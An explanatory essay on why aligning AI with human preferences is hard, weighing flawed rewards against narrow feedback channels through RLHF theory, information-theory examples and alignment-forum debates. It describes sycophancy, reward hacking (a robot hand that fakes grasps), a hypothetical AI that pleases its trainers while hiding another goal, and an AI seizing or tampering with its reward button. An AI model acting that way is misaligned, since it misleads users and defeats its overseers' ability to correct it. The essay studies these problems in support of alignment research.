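# Flawed Rewards or Narrow Channels: Why It Is Hard to Align AI with Human Preferences

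## The two explanations and how models are trained on human preferences

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Most current work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write, answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Developers cannot spell out in code how a model should behave in every situation. Instead, they collect people's judgements of what the model produces, turn those judgements into a score, and adjust the model until it scores well. This makes models much more useful, but they also pick up behaviour nobody wanted.

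Two common explanations differ on the main reason it is hard to align AI with human preferences. The flawed-reward explanation is that the score used in training favours the wrong things. The narrow-channel explanation is that clicks, ratings and short corrections carry too little information about what people want. Both depend on the distinction between what a person wants (the target preference) and the feedback they give.

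Either explanation can account for flattery. Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan and gets two answers. Both correctly point out that the rent is too high, but one praises the plan first. The user gives that one a thumbs-up. If many users do the same, and training makes well-liked answers more likely, the assistant will end up praising bad plans. Perhaps the developer rewarded approval when the user needed good advice. Or perhaps the user liked the clear layout of the answer with praise and had no way to say so with one click.

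Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that models already show it before any training on human feedback, and that this training has not eliminated it and sometimes makes it worse. The paper leaves open how much of the behaviour the feedback causes.

### How developers train a model on preferences

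Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next word in text from the web and other sources. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal about what people tend to like before anyone rates its answers.

The usual next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper and colleagues divide it into three steps, which developers often repeat. The developer first samples answers from the pretrained model and asks people to judge them. Most often, people make a preference comparison, in which they see two answers to the same request and pick the better one.

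People cannot judge every answer that the model will produce during training, so the developer next trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The reward model gives each answer x a number, r(x). In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

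If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the choices people made.

The last step is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of

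r(x) − β · log(p_new(x) / p_start(x))

Here p_start(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities that the starting model and the new model give to answer x, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

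The penalty also determines how much a small error in the reward changes the model's answers. In theory, the best new model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(x)/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores every flattering answer one point above every other answer. Ideal training then produces flattery in about 40% of answers when β is 1 and about 97% when β is 0.2. The starting model still matters in both cases, and Casper and colleagues cite work that treats this kind of training as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior belief.

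Human comparisons are only one source of reward. A reward function is any rule that scores a model's behaviour during training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lists reward options for an agent that maintains a company's software. The developer could count how many unit tests the code passes. A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code gives the right result. The developer could also train a reward model on human annotations, or derive a reward from a constitution, which is a written set of principles about helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. In practice, another language model often uses the principles to score the agent's behaviour. A developer can also combine all of these methods.

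Each of these rewards is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target preference. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want.

### Bits, mutual information and channel capacity

The narrow-channel explanation uses terms from information theory, the mathematics of communication. A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If a user wants one of eight styles of answer and the developer has no idea which, three reliable yes-or-no replies are enough to identify it, because each reply can halve the possibilities, from eight to four to two to one. For N equally likely possibilities, the number of bits is log₂ N, so 20 bits are enough to pick one item out of about a million.

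A preference comparison has two possible results, so it can carry at most one bit of information. It carries less if the developer could have guessed the result. For example, if the developer is already 90% confident that a particular answer will win, the comparison carries about 0.47 bits on average.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, also in bits. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer either of two answers and hits the wrong button one time in ten. The mutual information between the click and the preference is then 0.53 bits, because noise removes the other 0.47. Real annotators are noisier. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% between annotators or between annotators and researchers. If both answers are equally likely to win, one person's click at those rates reveals only 0.05 to 0.22 bits about another person's choice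 on the same pair.

Channel capacity is the most information a channel can carry per use. The button that misfires one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits per click. A five-point rating scale can carry at most 2.3 bits. One word from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry up to 15.6 bits, though ordinary English carries far less because context makes most words easy to guess. This difference in capacity is the basic reason to expect a written correction to convey more information than a thumbs-up.

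However, bits do not measure how much depends on an answer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. Whether to press it is a one-bit choice. Mutual information is also the same whether clicks match a person's preferences or reverse them. A person who always clicks on the answer they like less transmits a full bit per click, but a reward model that assumes they click on the answer they prefer learns the opposite of their preferences.

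### The flawed-reward explanation

Amodei and colleagues wrote one of the standard statements of the flawed-reward explanation. They sorted accidents in machine learning by where the design went wrong. In one category, the designer picks the wrong objective, and maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so more data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

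They illustrate the category with an imaginary cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot can earn the reward by switching off its vision or covering the mess with something opaque. If its reward depends only on moving a box across a room, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't include anything about vases. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage walls, electrical sockets and countless other things, and nobody can list them all in advance.

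In these examples the designer wrote a bad rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that rewards learned from people have a similar defect. In point 20 of his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of human ratings will therefore predict these errors too, and a system that maximises the predicted ratings will seek out the cases where people rate wrongly.

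It matters that the errors are systematic. If three people each hit the wrong button one time in ten, independently, a majority vote is wrong only about 3% of the time. But if all three overrate flattery, the vote is wrong whenever that bias decides their choice, and adding thirty more raters with the same bias would not help.

In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, two people argue over Yudkowsky's point. The questioner accepts that ratings are biased but asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other replies that a small error would be fine if it stayed small everywhere, but that in many situations ratings are wildly wrong about what people want. The everyday examples are milder. For instance, queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memory of it, so people rating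 the day from memory overrate it.

The questioner then suggests that if a powerful AI were given a trillion examples of happy situations, perhaps no important ambiguity about happiness would remain. The respondent replies that the AI would probably form a human-like concept of happiness even without labels, but that heavy training on ratings would direct its behaviour at the rating process itself. Both sides rely on intuition and offer no experiment.

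Yudkowsky claims that people are not on course to solve the difficulties on his list in time, on the first attempt that counts. Despite his tone, he writes in the list's introduction on MIRI's website that he does not consider any of them impossible to solve in principle.

Steven Byrnes defends this explanation more recently in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. His first example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by reinforcement learning. It becomes very good at winning if it is rewarded with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and very good at losing if the two signs are swapped. The reward function is a tiny piece of the code that determines what the system ends up doing, yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will have only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He expects a powerful agent with the wrong reward function to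 be indifferent to whether people live or die.

Byrnes uses the example of a penalty for lying to show why the right reward function is hard to find. In practice, it is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, since nobody can penalize a lie that goes unnoticed, even though the first sounds sensible and the second sounds dangerous. He still thinks a solution may exist. His companion post, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions do not produce ruthless agents.

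Byrnes writes about future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he says that aligning them is a different and much harder problem than aligning today's language models. His argument is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots. One commenter on his post thinks he separates the two too sharply, because developers already train language models with rewards that another model derives from written specifications, and few people study how different rewards would change the result.

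### The narrow-channel explanation

Elon Musk gives the broadest version of the narrow-channel explanation in an interview about Neuralink, his brain-implant company. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he recalls asking himself what would make it hard to align "collective human will" with AI, and answering that it was the low data rate of humans, especially their slow output. He compares people to a plant whose owner would like to make it happy but gets almost no signal from it. If implants raised human output by three, six or more orders of magnitude, he argues, people could align AI more closely with their will. He says the idea may help but is no panacea.

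Musk estimates that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. He reasons that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words) in that time. This treats a token as one bit, but a token can carry several. At ten bits per token, a person would exceed his limit after 8,640 tokens, which a talkative person may well produce. Human output is still tiny compared with what a computer can send, so his comparison largely holds.

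A more serious complication comes from Musk's own remark, earlier in the interview, that a meme works like data compression. He explains that the listener already has the template for the idea, so a small addition conveys a great deal. By the same reasoning, a model that already knows a lot about people could learn much from a few words, and the raw data rate would be a poor guide to how much people can communicate to it.

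Musk's remedy is also some way off. Fortune (2024), reporting on the 3 August interview, stressed that Neuralink would first treat damaged neurons, and that implants for healthy people would come only after thousands of patients had used them for years. But even then, the implants may not help with alignment. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who responded to Musk with Nick Bostrom's reasons for thinking that they are unlikely to.

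The phrase "narrow channel" appears in *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 post in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab previewed a new type of model. The company argues that a person and a current model have to take turns. The model receives nothing until the user has finished typing or speaking, and nothing new while it is answering. The company believes this limits how much of a person's knowledge, intent and judgement can reach the model, and compares it to resolving a crucial disagreement over email. Its own model processes audio, video and text in 200-millisecond slices, so a person can interrupt it or show it something while it is speaking.

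The post and nearly all of its evidence are about collaboration. Thinking Machines reports that its model takes its turn in a spoken conversation after 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the fast setting of OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0. On a benchmark that includes interruptions and background speech, it scores 77.8 compared with 46.8. The only safety result is a 99.0% refusal rate on Harmbench, a collection of harmful requests, where the competing models refuse between 98.0% and 100%. None of these results test whether a wider channel brings a model's behaviour closer to what people want, and the company lists alignment as a subject for future research. Its channel also operates while someone uses a finished model, whereas comparisons and ratings shape the model during training.

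Academic papers contain more cautious versions of the same idea, and these do concern alignment. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between how informative feedback is and how easily people can give it. Comparisons are quick but do not show how strongly someone prefers an answer. Numerical scores are more expressive, but people find them harder to give and use the scale inconsistently. Language can convey much more per judgement and so reduce ambiguity about the goal, but it is hard to turn into a reward because people speak imprecisely.

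Amodei and colleagues describe a designer who has a reliable way to evaluate behaviour, such as asking a person, but cannot use it often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. It can check with the people in the office only occasionally, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers.

### Why the two explanations are easy to confuse

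The contrast between the two explanations comes from comparing research papers on reward, essays about future agents, an interview about brain implants and a company's announcement of a speech model. None of these sources draws the contrast itself, and several of the people cited accept both explanations. Amodei and colleagues include wrong objectives and expensive evaluation in the same list of problems. Later in his interview, Musk also warns that a powerful AI with a badly chosen objective could kill people to satisfy it.

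The explanations also overlap because a reward is itself a channel through which information about the target preference reaches the model. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers used people's judgements of flat images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the annotators could not tell the difference. The reward was wrong because it favoured the appearance of a grasp, and the channel was too narrow because a flat image leaves out depth. More judgements of the same images would have repeated the mistake, but a view from a second angle might well have exposed it.

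The same survey gives an example in which an evaluator always judges actions of type A to be worth 1, but judges actions of type B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the other 60%. A wins 60% of comparisons, even though B is worth 4 on average. The reward stays wrong however many comparisons the developer collects, because they only confirm that A usually wins. The developer lacks information about how strong the preferences are, though, and a comparison cannot show that.

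Marklund and colleagues put this overlap into mathematics. In their model a designer has true preferences over outcomes, r*, and encodes something about them in a message of k bits. An agent then builds a proxy reward, r̂, from the message alone. They show that

k ≥ I(r*; r̂)

where I stands for mutual information. In other words, the proxy cannot contain more information about the designer's preferences than the designer sent. A thousand comparisons yield at most a thousand bits, no matter how large the reward model is. The authors go on to argue that, for a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward based on outcomes, safe behaviour would require an impractically large number of bits. On this account the reward is flawed because the message was too short.

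The inequality makes enough bits necessary in Marklund and colleagues' model, but having enough bits does not make the reward right. A proxy equal to −r* contains just as much information about the designer's preferences as r*, yet they note that an agent maximising it would typically do far worse than one pursuing an unrelated reward. The model also assumes that information about the designer's preferences reaches the proxy only through the message. For a language model, that is true only if the message includes the pretraining text, which is full of evidence about what people like and dislike. In that case, k is already enormous before anyone gives feedback.

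## What each explanation predicts, and a third possibility

The two explanations are easier to tell apart in a small example. Suppose a person asks an assistant to comment on business plans. They may want the comments to be short or long, use plain or technical language, include worked figures or leave them out, and open with criticism or praise. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible target preferences. If all 16 are equally likely, identifying this person's takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Say they want short, plain comments that include figures and open with criticism.

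### Three ways to miss the target

The simplest way to miss the right candidate is to stop asking too early. The assistant asks whether comments should be short and gets a reliable yes, which leaves eight candidates. It asks about plain language and gets another yes, which leaves four. If the developer stops there, the assistant has to guess, with a one in four chance of being right. Two more reliable answers would identify the right candidate. If the answers are noisy, the assistant needs more of them. With the button that misfires one time in ten, each click provides 0.53 bits, so the assistant needs at least eight clicks and usually more. This is the clearest case of the narrow-channel explanation, because more feedback of the same kind solves the problem.

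Biased labels, by contrast, make the learner more confident in the wrong target as they accumulate. Suppose the developer hires raters who pick the longer of two comments 70% of the time because length looks like effort. The learner assumes that each label has a 70% chance of matching what the person wants, and it starts with even odds on length. Each vote for the longer comment multiplies the odds that the person wants long comments by 7/3, and each vote for the shorter one divides them by 7/3. After ten labels, split seven to three, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. With the same split, they reach about 880 to 1 after 20 labels and about 23 million to 1 after 50. The learner may still get the other three traits right.

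Someone who favours the narrow-channel explanation could correctly object that these labels carry no information about the length the person wants, since the raters would have picked long comments 70% of the time either way. A learner that accounted for this bias would ignore the labels and stay at even odds. But the learner's confident error comes from a false assumption about what a label means, which the developer built into the reward.

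The last way feedback can miss the target preference is by leaving out a comparison. Suppose the labels are perfectly reliable, but every comment the assistant drafts opens with praise. Raters can settle length, language and figures, but two candidate preferences remain, one for opening with praise and one for opening with criticism. More labels would not decide between them, because raters never see a comment that opens with criticism. Theorists call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited feedback of this kind would not single out the target preference.

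Both explanations can account for this case. On the narrow-channel explanation, only three of the four bits arrived. On the flawed-reward explanation, the reward model must score a comment that opens with criticism, and that score is a guess. If the guess is wrong, the reward does not match what the person wants, which researchers call reward misspecification. In this case, more labels of the same kind would not correct it. The robotic hand that Casper and colleagues describe is a similar case, because every image its raters saw left out depth. It is more useful to ask what would repair the problem than which explanation it fits. For the comments, one new pair in which one comment opens with criticism would be enough.

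### When the model knows the preference but does not adopt it

A third possibility is that the assistant receives all four bits and can correctly describe what the person wants, but still opens with praise because it has not adopted that preference.

A model has adopted a preference, in the sense used here, if its behaviour keeps serving that preference in situations unlike those in training, even when other behaviour would score better. This need not involve feelings. A model can fail to adopt a preference even if the reward was right. For example, it might have learned to write whatever the rater likes. While the rater is present, this looks the same as serving the person. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation and have looked for it in experiments with small agents.

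In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Nate Soares of MIRI writes that the "lion's share" of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. He does not picture a practical AI as organised around a single objective, with a slot where the developer could insert the right one.

### What should happen when a developer changes one thing

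The three explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when a developer changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. The predictions below follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

| Change | Flawed reward | Narrow channel | Understood but not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More feedback of the same kind | The model becomes surer of the wrong target | Behaviour improves until the target is clear, unless the feedback never covers some trait | The model knows more about the target, but may not act on it in new situations |
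| Richer feedback per judgement | Little help if the richer feedback has the same bias | Faster improvement per judgement | Little help |
| Corrected reward, same amount of feedback | Large improvement | Little improvement | Better behaviour in training, which may not last outside it |
| Stronger optimisation | The score rises while behaviour gets worse | Little harm, except where the model has guessed | More effective pursuit of the wrong goal |
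| More prior knowledge | Little help, and possibly better ways to exploit the reward | Large improvement, because fewer bits are missing | Better understanding with the same behaviour |
| Asking the model to state the wish it has just violated | Often a correct answer, if the model had another source of information | A wrong answer or a guess | A correct answer |

For the 16 candidates, stronger optimisation can greatly amplify a moderate bias in the labels. If raters pick long comments 70% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores long comments higher by the logarithm of 7/3, or 0.85 points. Suppose half of the starting model's comments are long. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, ideal training raises that share to 70%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, it raises the share to 98.6%.

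However, if no rater ever sees criticism first, the labels create no gap in score between the two openings. Ideal training would then leave the openings unchanged, no matter how hard the developer optimised. But a real reward model is a neural network, which gives some accidental score to a trait it has never seen, and training can amplify that score too. This row of the table therefore distinguishes the explanations less clearly than the arithmetic suggests.

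Prior knowledge distinguishes the two explanations better. Suppose the pretraining text leads the assistant to expect, with odds of 9 to 1, that a business owner wants short comments. With honest feedback, learning which length the owner prefers then takes 0.47 bits on average instead of one. With the biased labels, the same prior only delays the mistake. After ten labels the odds are 3.3 to 1 in favour of long comments, and after 20 they are about 98 to 1.

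The last row describes the easiest test to run. If an assistant has just praised a bad plan but can then identify that the user wanted criticism first, missing information is a poor explanation of the failure. But a correct answer does not show whether the reward was wrong or the model failed to adopt the preference. A model can identify the preference from the user's own words and still follow a reward that favours praise. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would have to correct the reward and see whether the behaviour changes, including in new situations. The test is also imperfect because the question may prompt the model to work out a preference that it had not worked out when it acted.

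### Wentworth on getting enough bits

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a version of the narrow-channel explanation that is explicitly about alignment. In the summary of his talk *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 1)*, he writes that the central challenge is to get enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search down to solutions compatible with those values. On this view, most solutions that look good are not good, and only information about what people value can rule out the bad ones.

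Wentworth thinks the necessary information may be more compact than it seems. He agrees that human values are complicated, but thinks that whatever generates them from large amounts of data about the world could be fairly simple. If researchers worked out these generators, he argues, they could give an AI similar data, and it should be able to reconstruct human values to within the ordinary variation between people. As one questioner describes the underlying estimate, the genome is small, so the inborn part can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of fuzzy face detectors.

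Other commenters doubt the estimate. One objects that Wentworth excludes too many genes as mere biology. The genes that build the thyroid, for instance, are relevant because thyroid disorders affect mood and therefore the values people express. Another points out that much of what people care about comes from culture. Wentworth finds this plausible but says it mostly doesn't affect his argument, because culture would reach the AI through the data, as the rest of the environment would.

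In a longer exchange on the same page, a commenter questions whether the number of bits is the problem at all. The commenter says that anyone can collect information about human values by aiming a camera at the world or reading the internet, but nobody knows how to use this information to make a powerful system bring about one particular result. Wentworth replies that getting the information and using it are the same problem, because a bit is the ability to cut a set of possibilities in half. On this view, if people cannot use some information to narrow the search, they do not really have information about values.

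The commenter rejects this definition. Channel capacity is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will do a task well with the messages. Two people with an excellent connection but no common language have a translation problem, even though they have plenty of capacity.

The 16 candidates show that each of them has a point. Suppose the person answers four questions by pressing a green or a red button, and the assistant does not know which colour means yes. The four presses give four bits to an onlooker who knows the code. The assistant can narrow the 16 candidates to two, but these are exact opposites, so it still has even odds on every trait. One more bit, about what green means, would tell it which of the two is right. Wentworth can therefore count a missing translation as missing information, and sometimes very little information is needed to supply it.

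But his definition doesn't cover the commenter's other complaint, that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI any particular values, even after finding the right ones. Once the assistant has decoded the presses, more messages about the person's taste won't make it act on them. This complaint is the third possibility again, and it is a stronger claim than the phone-line comparison supports.

Wentworth moves some way in this direction himself, saying later in the exchange that the difficulty is "not so much getting enough bits" as getting bits that are really about human values. The summary of *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)* calls a version of this, the pointers problem, the most important barrier to alignment. People's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, which they can only infer. An AI would have to find the matching things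 in its own picture. A faster connection would not obviously help with that, so Wentworth's final position is much further from Musk's than his opening sentence suggests.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

If pretraining already gives a model most of the information about human preferences, that should count against the narrow-channel explanation. Matthew Barnett (2023) made a related argument against MIRI's researchers in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. His main evidence was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

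Barnett separates three achievements: an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult and that distinguishes good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person would, and an AI that cares about maximising that function. He agrees that MIRI never thought understanding was the hard part. But he argues that MIRI used to present the other two as hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to providing the function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. It also generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said.

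Barnett bases much of his case on old texts. In an essay on wishes, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be further from its centre. The wish leaves out that she should be alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because the instruction omits other things Mickey cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron.

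A year later, he regretted his careless wording but kept the main claim. He says that around 2015, many AI safety theorists imagined an AI that would be given an exact goal and pursue it rigidly, so that a subtle mistake in the goal would lead to disaster. He argues that language models mostly don't behave like that, since they usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

Barnett's argument weakens an old form of the flawed-reward explanation, in which a programmer writes down a goal and forgets a term. A model that works out what people mean can fill in many of the forgotten terms. The argument also weakens the narrow-channel explanation, because a short instruction can now convey a very complicated preference. One participant in the discussion summarized this as a piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good, and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

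### Yudkowsky's reply and the argument over preferences

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict something as simple as what a person will give a thumbs-up. He thinks it is hard to get anything in particular into an AI's preferences. Human values matter to his argument because their complexity makes this already unreliable step harder than it would be if the developer had to convey only a single bit. Better prediction helps, he wrote, only as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He also admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, so its older essays did not carefully separate prediction from preference.

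Barnett answered, correctly, that most of this missed his point, since he had said several times that MIRI never doubted an AI could understand people. But Yudkowsky's reply still limits what follows from Barnett's argument, because a function that people can consult helps with alignment only if something makes a powerful system act on it. Another participant pointed out that code could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also very short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others called the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone lacks context and is too slow to consult on every decision, whereas a language model could be built into the system.

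One defender of MIRI's position argues that preferences are harder to instil than knowledge because reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values. An AI with mistaken ideas about chemistry will make wrong predictions, and whatever caused the mistake will probably hurt it in other subjects too, but an AI that cares nothing for human welfare can still be excellent at chemistry. A critic replies that this depends on the training. If half of the training examples reward the model for doing the right thing, training pushes just as hard against bad behaviour as against false beliefs.

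The defender's answer is the strongest argument for the third possibility. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi could work out that pleasing its trainers is the best way to get the chance. It would then behave well in every training example and earn the same reward as an AI that wants what the trainers want, so the reward could not favour one over the other. As with the missing comparison among the 16 candidates, the training leaves something untested, in this case the AI's own goal. More labels on the same situations would not help, even if every label were correct.

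Another participant explained why prior knowledge might not help here either. More knowledge about the world reduces the extra bits needed to specify human values as a model's goal, but it also reduces the bits needed to specify every other goal. Suppose the intended goal takes ten bits to specify and a rival that fits the training equally well takes eight. If each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the rival is four times as likely to become the model's goal. If more knowledge reduces these to five and three bits, the rival is still four times as likely. So the table's prediction that prior knowledge will fix a narrow channel holds for the model's knowledge but may fail for the goal it ends up pursuing.

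In a later discussion, Yudkowsky added an objection that belongs to the flawed-reward explanation. He argued that nobody can connect a value function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist physically. If the function is a person pressing a button, a capable AI might discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett, who like Yudkowsky offered no experiment, thought that people could keep control of the evaluation because judging an output tends to be easier than producing it, and simpler tools could help them judge.

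### How far the two arguments go

Barnett's evidence is good on common human preferences but shows less about individual ones. If a model can explain and usually follow what people mean by an everyday request, then such requests don't go wrong because the model lacks information about common preferences. A model may also learn from pretraining that most business owners want short comments, but it still needs feedback to learn which of the 16 tastes a particular new user has.

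Barnett's evidence also comes from people asking GPT-4 questions, which involves little optimisation against its answers. A function can agree with ordinary people on ordinary cases and still be wrong on the strange cases that a strong optimiser would find. Soares said in the discussion that ordinary people cannot directly single out concepts that would be safe for a superintelligence to optimise, although sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly. He would therefore not be satisfied with a function that only matched ordinary human judgement. Barnett found this standard unreasonable and asked why MIRI had illustrated the problem with a broom and a cauldron if it really required better moral judgement than people have. That is a fair criticism of the illustrations, but it does not settle how accurate the function has to be.

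Yudkowsky's argument has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to test. It concerns superintelligence, so good behaviour by current models barely counts against it. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not have them. If no behaviour could count as evidence that an AI has adopted a preference, the third possibility would fit every outcome and therefore predict nothing. Testing it requires a situation where the adopted preference and its rival lead to different actions. In the pi example, this might be a situation where the AI no longer needs its trainers' approval. Researchers can build milder versions of this today, but a model that behaves well in them may still fail when the stakes are real.

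Both sides may also overestimate how much a developer needs to convey. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the most important motivations are those that make an AI reject opportunities for rogue behaviour. These don't have to resemble human motivations, and the AI doesn't have to care about the same long-term outcomes as people do. A defender of MIRI's view similarly guessed that it takes far fewer bits to make a superintelligence accept correction than to make it behave like a trustworthy human. He still thought the number was very large, and he expected training for competence to make an AI less inclined to accept correction. If conveying these more limited motivations is good enough, the narrow channel matters less for preventing disaster than for giving people what they want from day to day.

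### What "mainly" could mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "mainly", which can refer to the most frequent cause of failure, the cause whose removal would help most, or the cause that remains as models improve. Suppose a company investigates 100 complaints about its assistant. In 70, the assistant did not know the user's taste, and each user lost a minute correcting it. In 25, it flattered a bad idea because the reward favoured flattery, and each user lost an hour. In the remaining five, it understood an instruction and broke it even though the reward was right, and each user also lost an hour.

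Missing information is the most frequent cause, but removing it would save only 70 minutes in total, while correcting the reward would save 25 hours. With more capable models, the first group of complaints would probably shrink, because a model with more prior knowledge guesses people's tastes better. The flattery might shrink if the developer noticed it, or grow if the model became better at finding whatever raters reward. The effect on the last five is hardest to predict.

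Musk's proposal for brain implants is a claim about what would help most. Barnett mostly describes how models behaved in 2023, while Soares and Yudkowsky write about what will still be unsolved when AI is far more capable than people. These claims could all be true. Counting complaints about current products can test only claims about how common each cause is. To find out which cause will remain as models become more capable, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger models trained with the same reward and the same amount of feedback.

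## Theory of optimising a flawed reward

Stronger optimisation produces answers with higher scores, but whether those answers are better depends on the errors in the score. Theorists have worked out what happens for several kinds of error. Some shrink with more feedback, as the narrow-channel explanation predicts. Correcting others requires a different reward, or feedback on different answers.

### Why the highest-scoring answer is usually overrated

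Best-of-N sampling is the easiest method to analyse. The language model writes N answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose each answer has a true value V, which measures how well it fits the target preference. The reward model gives it the score U = V + X, where X is an error. Among the AI model's answers, V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is therefore right on average, but a typical score is off by about one point.

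*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the largest of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, M_N standard deviations above the mean, where M_N is at most √(2 ln N). For N = 100, M_N is about 2.51. The variances of V and X add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so on average half of the winning score does too, leaving a true value of about 1.77.

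Selection causes this gap. Before selection, positive and negative errors cancel out. But an answer is more likely to win if its error is positive, so the winner usually has both a high true value and a positive error. The error contributes more to the winning score when errors are larger. If X has a standard deviation of 3, the winning score averages 7.93, but V accounts for only a tenth of the variation in scores, and the winner's true value falls to about 0.79. A perfect reward model would have picked an answer with a true value of 2.51.

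In general, the winner's average true value is

M_N · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. This is always positive, and it grows with N, so independent normal error wastes effort but does not reverse the gain. The waste can be large, though. With an error of standard deviation 3, even the best of 10,000 answers is worth only about 1.22.

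The narrow-channel explanation fits this case well. By a standard formula, each score provides ½ log₂(1 + σ_V²/σ_X²) bits of information about the true value. That is 0.5 bits when the error's standard deviation is 1, and 0.08 bits when it is 3. If nine people with independent errors score every answer, averaging their scores reduces the error's standard deviation from 3 to 1, and the highest-scoring of 100 answers again has an expected true value of 1.77. The developer needs more feedback of the same kind but doesn't need to change the reward.

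### When more optimisation makes things worse

The gain can reverse if the highest scores come from errors. Suppose an answer's true value equals its score's percentile, so that an answer at the 70th percentile is worth 0.70, except that the top 1% of answers exploit a weakness in the reward model and are worth nothing. A random answer is then worth 0.49 on average. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is worth 0.81 on average, but the highest-scoring of 100 is worth only 0.36, and the highest-scoring of 500 about 0.01.

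*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point where further optimisation stops increasing true value. In this example, the threshold is about 10 answers. The paper derives an equation for the threshold, but solving it exactly requires knowing the true value of answers at each proxy score. A developer who knew those values would have little need for the proxy.

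This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, where too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, where it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the measure's error, meaning how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction to the training of general-purpose AI. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the true goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

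Developers hope that the KL penalty will protect against errors in the reward model, because the reward model is more reliable on answers like the starting model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty may fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

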